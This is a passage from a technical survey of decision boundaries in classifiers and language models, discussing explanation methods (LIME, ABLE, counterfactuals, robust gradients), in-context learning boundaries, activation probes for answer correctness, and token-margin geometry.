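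DBA and LIME gave nearly equal results on photographs of celebrities, where the network had to separate smiling women from everyone else. The average distance to the boundary was 2.0 along DBA's directions and 2.1 along LIME's. Both methods showed that the network was also sensitive to open mouths and blurred images. A method that highlights important pixels could not have shown the effect of blur. However, the attributes may not mean exactly what their names suggest. If all the men in the annotated images have short hair, the attribute "male" will partly measure hair length.

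For one heart patient, DBA and LIME gave contradictory explanations. DBA's coefficients indicated that a higher number of major blood vessels made a diagnosis of heart disease much more likely, while LIME's indicated the opposite. Both could be correct, because this feature may have one effect near the patient and another near the boundary, but a doctor who saw only one explanation would not know that.

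Vlassopoulos and colleagues compared explanations with a rule and with distances to the boundary. They did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the network's decisions.

### Stability and the choice of neighbourhood

LIME's samples are random, so running it twice can give different explanations. A small σ makes this worse, because few samples then have much weight. In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on six tabular datasets, with three kinds of network for each. They added slight noise to an input and compared its five most important features before and after. Their stability score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so four shared features give 4/6, or 0.67.

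They also propose a method that uses adversarial attacks to find the boundary. It takes 150 slightly noisy copies of the input, changes each until its label flips, then changes it again until the label flips back. The method then fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs of points, which lie close to the boundary on opposite sides. The fidelity score in the table measures how well the simple model reproduces the network's probabilities, with 1 for a perfect match. GLIME is a variant of LIME designed to be more stable.

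| Method | Average fidelity | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE with projected gradient descent | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with an attack that needs no gradients | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |

The gain in stability is small on average, and GLIME scored slightly higher than one version of ABLE. But LIME was much less stable in some cases. For one network trained on forest data, LIME's stability was 0.311, so on average only two or three of the five features remained when noise was added.

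The fidelity scores are harder to compare because Khadka and colleagues tested each method on samples from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's samples lay within 0.2 of the input, and a small area is usually easier to fit with a linear model. When the radius increased to 1, ABLE's average fidelity fell only from 0.908 to 0.890, so the size of the area may not account for the whole gap. A high stability score also does not make an explanation correct, since a method that listed the same five features for every input would be perfectly stable.

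Model owners can also deliberately manipulate explanations that rely on artificial samples. Suppose a lender's model decides by postcode for real applicants, but by income for combinations of features that no real applicant has. Many of LIME's random samples would be such combinations, so LIME could attribute a real applicant's decision to income even though it depended on postcode. Methods that explore the boundary with unrealistic inputs have the same weakness.

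Formal proof can replace sampling, at least for small networks. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) computes regions of the input space where the label is guaranteed to stay the same. In a toy example with three features, the regions for the two classes covered almost the whole space, leaving a narrow gap that had to contain the decision boundary. The regions' formulas can include relationships between features, but long formulas can still be hard to read.

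### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have received a different label, for example "with an income of £45,000, you would have got the loan". In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for automated decisions and discussed using them to understand a decision, contest it and change future ones.

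The smallest change that reaches the boundary depends on how one measures the size of a change. In the worked example at the start, where x = (2, 1) and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the smallest change in ordinary distance lowers the first feature by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. If size is instead the sum of the changes in the features, the smallest change lowers only the second feature, by 1.25. If size is the largest change in any one feature (the max norm), both features fall by 0.71. All three changes reach the same boundary, but the person would receive different advice depending on which one is used. The advice also applies to only one trained model, since an equally accurate one may have a different boundary.

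Researchers also look for adversarial perturbations by searching for the smallest change that alters a label. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) therefore calls counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally equivalent, and attributes the difference between them to what the changed features mean. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that they differ formally in how the new label relates to the true one and in how strictly the changed input must be close to the original. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual's new label may be correct, since a loan applicant with a higher income may really deserve the loan. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under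 which common methods for the two tasks are equivalent, and derives limits on how far apart their results can be.

In a table of loan applications, even the smallest change is readable because every feature has a meaning, whereas a single pixel in an image means almost nothing. In the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Paiton's group studied, a change of length 0.25 was enough to flip the label of almost every image. Spread evenly, a change of that length alters each colour value by about one level out of 255. By comparison, drawing the bar that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 takes a change of length 3. A search for the smallest change therefore stops at faint noise long before it reaches anything a person would recognise. The noise correctly shows where the label changes, but it doesn't give a person a usable reason for the decision.

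One way to avoid noise is to require counterfactuals to resemble real data. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) argues that a counterfactual's quality depends on more than its closeness to the boundary, because crossing a nearby boundary may lead to an area with few examples of the new class. The paper therefore also measures the distance to the nearest examples of that class.

### Prototypes of ambiguous images

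An image generator can also keep boundary examples realistic. Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, used one to summarise the boundary with a few typical images, called prototypes. These describe the classifier's difficult cases in general, but they could also help explain why it was unsure about a particular image. The method works as follows:

1. Train a generator to produce images that look real and that the classifier finds hard to assign to either of two classes.
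2. Generate 15,000 images and keep only those with low-confidence predictions.
3. Take each image's representation in the classifier's last hidden layer, reduce its dimensions with UMAP, and group similar images into 3 to 15 clusters.
4. Show the medoid of each cluster, which is the image with the smallest total distance to the others.
5. Use GradientSHAP, a method that scores how much each pixel contributes to the output, to examine why the prototype is ambiguous.

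They tested three small convolutional networks on each of five pairs of classes. Three pairs came from MNIST (7 and 1, 8 and 0, 5 and 3) and two from Fashion-MNIST (dress and top, sneaker and sandal).

Gomes and colleagues describe in detail the pair with the best-separated clusters, 7 and 1. The prototypes differed mainly in how far the digit was rotated, and all of them lacked part of the top of the 7. According to GradientSHAP, the top corner and the middle line favoured 7, while pixels in the centre favoured 1. The researchers suggest that images that confuse this network typically lack part of the top. A person can understand that suggestion and test it, for example by erasing part of the top of real 7s and checking whether the network becomes less confident.

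The generator was the main weakness. Filtering removed 86% of the images on average, and the remaining ones were much less realistic by a standard measure. A feature that all the prototypes share might therefore come from the generator rather than the classifier. The clusters were only moderately distinct, with silhouette scores of 0.26 to 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, and UMAP can exaggerate the separation between groups. Gomes and colleagues judged the prototypes by eye and did not test whether the prototypes helped users. They also selected images by confidence, not by distance to the boundary.

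In *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, Yousefzadeh (2023) claims to generate text that explains why an image is ambiguous. The text is based on the image's distances in latent space to the decision boundary and to the training images. The paper is an unfinished draft, so the claim needs independent testing.

### Recognisable gradients in robust networks

Changing the classifier, rather than the search, can also make its boundary easier to interpret. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reported that the gradients of adversarially trained networks highlight features that people notice, such as edges, while ordinary networks' gradients look like noise. Later researchers found the same with other robust training methods, and *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) found it in networks that label every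 part of an image. In some robust networks, repeatedly changing an image along the gradient for a class produces a crude picture of that class. This picture lies well inside the class's region, so it is only indirect evidence about the boundary.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warns that claims about agreement with human vision rest mostly on visualisations. A gradient that looks like a dog may please a viewer without helping them predict when the network will fail.

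In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) attribute the effect to the shape of the boundary. For a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere. In a ReLU network, the gradient at an image may be perpendicular only to an imaginary extension of some piece of the boundary. They argue that robust networks have smoother boundaries, so their gradients reflect the real boundary nearby more accurately.

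To get similar explanations from ordinary networks, they developed boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG). It uses several attacks to look for the nearest boundary point x′ and gives feature i the score

(x_i − x′_i) × (average gradient for feature i on the line from x′ to x)

In the worked example, x is (2, 1) and x′ is (1.4, 0.2). The scores are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which add up to 1, the classifier's score at x.

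One test on 1,500 ImageNet images measured how much of the total attribution score fell inside a box drawn around the object. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the share was 54% for boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG), 50% for standard integrated gradients (which start from a fixed image, such as a black one) and 47% for the plain gradient. For an adversarially trained version, the shares were 74%, 65% and 60%, in the same order. Using only the gradient at the nearest boundary point did no better than the plain gradient on the ordinary network, so a single piece of the boundary may not be enough to explain a decision. The test also assumes that the network uses the object itself. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a correct explanation would get a low score.

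The evidence for the cause is less clear. The average difference between the gradient at an image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point fell from 8.48 in the ordinary network to 0.41 in a robust one. Two vectors of length 1 can differ by at most 2, so the gradients were not all scaled to length 1, and these figures depend on their lengths as well as their directions. Some of the fall could come from shorter gradients rather than closer agreement in direction.

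Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a different explanation. They assume that real images lie on a thin, curved surface in the input space, called a manifold. At each image, the gradient has one part along this surface and another at right angles to it:

‖gradient‖² = ‖part along the surface‖² + ‖part off the surface‖²

Robust training tends to shrink both parts of the gradient. The part pointing off the surface shrinks first because losing it reduces accuracy only slightly, while shrinking the part along the surface makes the classes harder to tell apart. For example, if the part along the surface has length 3 and the other has length 4, the part along the surface accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the squared length. If the other part shrinks to 1, that share rises to 90%, and the gradient looks more like a change between real images.

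This account predicts that too much robustness will make gradients less recognisable again, because training will eventually shrink the useful part too. Srinivas and colleagues observed recognisability peak and then fall on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robust training, and accuracy also fell beyond the peak. They measured recognisability by comparing the gradients with those from an image generator, using an automatic measure of visual similarity that earlier work had found to match human perception well.

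The two explanations are compatible. Smoother boundaries can explain why a gradient describes the nearby boundary, but not why that boundary should correspond to visible features. The manifold argument addresses this, though Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training has this effect. Other researchers suggest that robust networks stop using features that imperceptible changes can alter. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found that, conversely, training networks to have recognisable gradients made them more robust to attacks.

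Even in an adversarially trained network, the smallest change that flips an image's label may be too small to see. For more than a quarter of the images that Paiton's group tested, the boundary was still so close that a counterfactual would look like the original photograph, even though the network would label it differently.

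## Boundaries and confidence in language models

A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary and uses the logits to choose the next token, so it is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. Researchers can get a smaller classifier from it through in-context learning, where they put labelled examples in the prompt and ask for the label of a new input. They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. This training determines where the probe's boundary lies, so a clear boundary may have nothing to do with how the model chooses tokens.

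### Drawing a boundary from a prompt

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, asked language models to classify points given by two coordinates. In each task, the points formed two clusters that a straight line can separate, a small circle inside a larger one, or two interlocking half-moons. The prompt began with an instruction to answer only "Foo" or "Bar", followed by labeled examples (128 in the main comparison) written as pairs of whole numbers, and ended with a new, unlabeled pair.

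To draw the boundary, they kept the examples fixed and queried the model once for each of the 2,500 points on a 50 × 50 grid. They compared the logits of the two label tokens for open models, which had 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and used the generated word for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

Even when a straight line could separate the classes, every language model shown had fragmented decision regions, while a support vector machine produced a smooth boundary. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B rose with the number of examples, much as a support vector machine's did, but their regions stayed fragmented even when accuracy was high.

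The boundary also depended on details unrelated to the task. It moved when Zhao and colleagues shuffled the same 32 examples or renamed the labels. Storing Llama-2-7B's weights in 4 bits instead of 8 also changed some predicted labels, mostly where the two labels had nearly equal probabilities. The researchers ran all the open models with 8-bit weights, so rounding may have caused some of the fragments.

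They judged smoothness from pictures. They also tried six text-classification tasks, but the prompts contained only each text's t-SNE coordinates, so the models were still labelling points without seeing the sentences.

### What made the boundaries smoother

Larger models did not have smoother boundaries. Increasing the number of examples from 8 to 256 did not make the boundaries smoother, and neither did training a model further on the examples in its prompt.

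Training on 1,000 other synthetic tasks made the boundaries smoother, especially when it changed the attention layers or the embedding layer rather than only the output layer. After training only on tasks with straight-line boundaries, Llama-3-8B also produced smoother boundaries for circles, half-moons, and tasks with three or four classes. The model may have learned that nearby points share a label. That rule suits these tasks, but a smooth boundary would be wrong for a task whose classes alternate over short distances.

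Zhao and colleagues also found the grid points where the model was least certain and added them to the prompt with their labels. This produced a smoother boundary and higher accuracy than adding the same number of random points. The labels came from a logistic regression that already classified the data perfectly, so the experiment shows which points are worth labelling, but the method still needs a source of correct labels.

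### A test on newer models

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They used 20 two-dimensional tasks, each with 60 labelled points and a 20 × 20 grid. They requested labels for 100 grid points per prompt, repeated this ten times in different orders, and kept the most common label for each point. Voting removes random errors, so these maps cannot show whether single answers have become less erratic since 2024.

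They compared the result with 252 conventional classifiers. The closest was a Gaussian process, a method that gives nearby points similar labels, which agreed with Claude on 91.6% of grid points. The disagreements, about 34 of 400 points per task, were mostly near the boundaries. Copying the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%. Claude's regions were therefore broadly sensible, but the match is weak evidence about its method, because any two good classifiers given the same 60 examples will agree on most points away from the boundary. For a second model, Qwen3-235B, the closest matches were also methods based on distance.

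The maps are a poor guide to tasks with more features. Garnelo and Czarnecki used random matrices to spread the two coordinates over 4 to 64 columns. The points still lay on a plane, and eight conventional classifiers did at least as well as before, but Claude's accuracy fell rapidly. On 11 larger tables, none of the 252 classifiers agreed with Claude on more than 64.8% of its predictions. Garnelo works for Fundamental Technologies, which develops models specifically for tables, so an independent replication would be useful.

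They also asked Claude to explain its predictions and write its rule as a formula. In six of the 20 tasks, both the predictions and the rule fitted the data. In four, only the predictions did, so the stated rule did not describe the boundary Claude used. In the other ten, neither fitted the data, but the rule could still have matched the predictions, which is the comparison that matters for interpretation.

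### Reading correctness from activations

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. They gave each language model a question followed by one of these answers and recorded its residual stream activations at the last token. The residual stream is the list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, and used the best layer of each.

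They measured success by AUC, the detection score used earlier for fragile images. Here it is the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The linear probes reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on questions not used in training.

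Cho and colleagues then reduced the activations to eight dimensions with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the directions that covary most with the label. In one comparison, a linear probe on these eight numbers had an AUC of 0.773. Scoring each answer by its distances from the two class centroids (the average activations of each class) gave 0.771, voting among the ten nearest examples gave 0.748, and estimating the local density of each class gave 0.701. Their appendix does not name the model used in this comparison.

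The first two scores are close partly because the two rules have the same form. As in the two-class Gaussian model, the boundary halfway between the centroids is a hyperplane, like the boundary of a linear probe. Training hardly improves on the hyperplane obtained from the averages. On nine named models, the two AUCs never differed by more than 0.02. One of the other geometric methods fell as much as 0.051 below the linear probe, contrary to the report that they all came within 0.02 as well.

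Local density probably scores low because densities in eight dimensions are hard to estimate from a limited number of examples. Cho and colleagues attribute the low score to the classes having similar shapes but different positions. That explanation fails because, with exact densities, the ratio of one class's density to the other's would be the best possible score, whatever the shapes.

### Does one direction suffice?

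From these scores, Cho and colleagues infer that "a single direction suffices to extract the confidence signal". Every linear probe uses a single direction, because its score w·h depends only on the component of the activations h along w. The claim is therefore informative only because more flexible rules gained little. On Qwen2-7B, for example, a rule that lets the two classes have different shapes raised the AUC from 0.910 to 0.921.

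The line between the two averages is not the best direction, though. With two classes, that line is the first direction PLS finds. A probe using only that direction scored 0.718 on GPT-2, compared with 0.758 using three dimensions, and 0.828 on Qwen2-7B, compared with 0.896 using five. Probes on all 11 models did best with two to eight dimensions. The extra dimensions probably help the probe correct its direction for activations that vary together. Another method, which learns its directions by swapping activations between examples, came within 0.011 of its best AUC using one direction on all five models tested. One direction is therefore nearly enough for a probe on TruthfulQA, if the method finds the right one.

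The direction does not carry over to other data. The table shows AUCs with five PLS dimensions. The last two columns are averages over three other question sets, on science, common sense and fact checking. For the last column, Cho and colleagues trained on several datasets, excluding the one they tested on.

| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on others | Trained on several datasets, tested on others |
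|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

A probe trained on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing on the other datasets, and worse than guessing for Mistral-7B. Training on several datasets barely helped GPT-2 but helped the larger models a lot, so their activations contain something that different kinds of question share. Cho and colleagues point out that their small models also lacked instruction tuning, so either size or instruction tuning could explain the difference.

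On a fifth dataset, HaluEval, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. A probe trained on HaluEval itself scored 0.99, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the TruthfulQA direction (cosine 0.08). Even the smallest GPT-2 scored 0.98 on HaluEval, but only 0.58 on the science questions. Such a weak model is unlikely to have learned nearly all the answers, so the HaluEval probe may be detecting how incorrect answers are worded.

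The researchers supplied the answers in all these tests, and the results also depend on that. When Qwen2-7B chose its own answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions, the AUC fell from 0.957 to 0.688. A supplied wrong answer is often one the model would not have chosen, and the probe may detect that mismatch. The mismatch is absent when the model chooses the wrong answer itself, which is when a warning would be most useful.

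Asking the model whether an answer was true, and scoring the answer by the probability of "yes", worked about as well as centroids on three datasets. On TruthfulQA, however, this method gave Qwen2-7B an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.93 for centroids. Poor calibration alone cannot explain that gap, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

### Information a probe can read and information the model uses

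A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not use that information. In one of the small constructed networks described earlier, a probe could perfectly read a hidden value that changed with the input but had no effect on the output.

Some control tests check whether a probe detects a simpler property instead of correctness. A probe that used only answer length had an AUC of 0.54, so length explains very little of the probes' performance. Cho and colleagues also added phrases such as "To be precise" to the start of answers. Probes trained on the original answers scored 0.926 on answers to unseen questions with these phrases added. This rules out dependence on the opening words, but the rest of each answer was unchanged, so the probes could still be detecting a style shared by incorrect answers.

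Testing whether the model uses a direction requires changing the activations and watching the model's output. Cho and colleagues did this by steering, which meant adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at one layer while the model generated answers to 617 unseen questions. For Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at the most negative setting and 52% at the most positive. Random directions and directions perpendicular to the probe's changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

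The direction influences what the model writes, but the effect is modest. The test counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct reference answers than with the incorrect ones, so steering could improve the score by changing the wording without making the answers truer. In five other models, the error rate fell by 2.8 to 10.0 points. The smallest fall was in Gemma-2-2B, where a control direction had a larger effect than the probe's direction, raising the error rate by 4.5 points.

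A second test, concept erasure, removed the direction from the activations, and AUC fell to about 0.5 in all five models tested. Cho and colleagues call the direction necessary, but they showed this only for linear probes applied to stored activations and did not measure the effect on the models' answers. As they acknowledge, erasure also cannot show how many directions encode the label, because removing one well-chosen direction is always enough to hide a two-class label from linear probes.

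The third test, distributed alignment search, is the swapping method mentioned above. It searches for a few directions along which swapping values between two answers from different classes flips the predicted label. The best number of directions was between one and five, which Cho and colleagues present as a limit on how many dimensions cause the effect. But the prediction again came from a classifier on stored activations, so the result limits how many directions that classifier needs. The number the language model uses is still unknown.

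### The margin between the top two tokens

A language model has its own decision boundaries, where the two highest-scoring next tokens tie. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) argues that studies like Zhao's cover only specially designed toy tasks and do not show how to find these boundaries in ordinary text generation.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) describes these boundaries geometrically. The last layer is linear, as in most image classifiers, with weights w_t and a constant b_t for each token t. Each token therefore has a region of the latent space with flat borders, and the model picks the token whose region contains the hidden state. The same formula as before converts the logit margin into the distance from the hidden state to a border.

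Mabrok calls the regions Voronoi regions, which are the sets of points nearest to each of several centres. The term is exact if the constants b_t are zero and all the weight vectors have the same length. Otherwise, the model can pick a token whose weight vector is not the nearest to the state. For example, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3) and zero constants, the state (2, 1) is closer to the first vector, but the logits are 2 and 3, so the model picks the second token.

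Mabrok also proposes measuring a step in this space by the Fisher–Rao length of the change it makes to the predicted probabilities. If only tokens a and b have appreciable probability, p and 1 − p, a small step δ has length

√(p(1 − p)) × |(w_a − w_b)·δ|

The first factor is 0.5 at a tie and 0.1 at p = 0.99, so a step of the same size counts five times as much at the boundary as where the model is nearly certain.

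The expressibility gap is the share of the latent space where the margin between the top two tokens is below a threshold ε, so that no token is a confident choice. For small ε, this region is a thin layer around the decision boundaries, and its volume is proportional to its thickness, as in Weyl's formula. Mabrok uses this to prove that the gap should grow in proportion to ε. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the growth was close to linear, with slopes of 0.87 to 1.12.

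The measurement agrees with the theory but hardly tests it, because almost any quantity that varies smoothly behaves this way near zero. For example, two people picked at random are about twice as likely to differ in height by less than 2 cm as by less than 1 cm, and explaining that requires no special geometry. The proof also assumes that all the hidden states lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the latent space, a hypothesis Mabrok supports with estimates of dimension and curvature. The paper's advice on designing and compressing models is a proposal based on these results.

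A small margin between tokens does not necessarily mean that the model's answer is uncertain. For example, "big" and "large" could have equal scores in a sentence whose meaning is settled. As with image classifiers, a large margin does not show that the answer is true.

### When harmless changes shift the average score

In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) study prompt changes that preserve meaning, such as typing errors, invisible characters and different formatting. They argue that the distance from the original prompt to the decision boundary can be misleading, because such changes may shift the average score.

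Suppose a model's score is M(x) = 1 − x², where a positive score means class 1. At the input x = 0, the score is 1. Random changes of +0.9 and −0.9 average to zero, but because M is curved, each lowers the score to 0.19, removing 81% of the margin.

For a score with Lipschitz constant γ, Zhou and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − φ, random changes to any of m inputs alter the score by less than

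C + cγ √(2n ln(2m/φ))

Here C is an upper limit on the size of the average shift, and each of the n input values changes independently by at most c. A label is safe if its score is further from the threshold than this quantity, which the paper calls a robustness radius. Unlike a certified radius, it measures change in the output, so smaller is better. Making γ very small does not help if C is large.

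Some parts of a language model may have no finite Lipschitz constant. A second formula replaces the last term with √(Vm/φ), where V is an upper limit on the variance of the change in score. With m = 100 inputs and φ = 0.05, this term is about 45 standard deviations, so the guarantee will often be too loose to be useful. Both formulas cover only random changes, not adversarial ones.

The proposed remedy, debiasing, subtracts a constant from the score. Suppose two prompts from different classes score 1 and −3, and typing errors lower both scores by 2 on average, to −1 and −5, so the first prompt gets the wrong label. Adding 2 to every score returns the perturbed prompts' scores to 1 and −3, and the original prompts, now at 3 and −1, keep their correct labels. If the errors had instead pushed the two scores across the threshold in opposite directions, no single constant could have corrected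 both.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, using 200 examples per task and 200 altered versions of each example. They found average shifts in a large proportion of the features they examined. In one plotted task, a suitable constant raised accuracy on altered prompts. In other cases, debiasing could not help, or the random changes had made the model more accurate. They selected only tasks where the model did reasonably well on the original prompts and the changes lowered performance by more than 1%, so the results do not show how common harmful shifts are in general.
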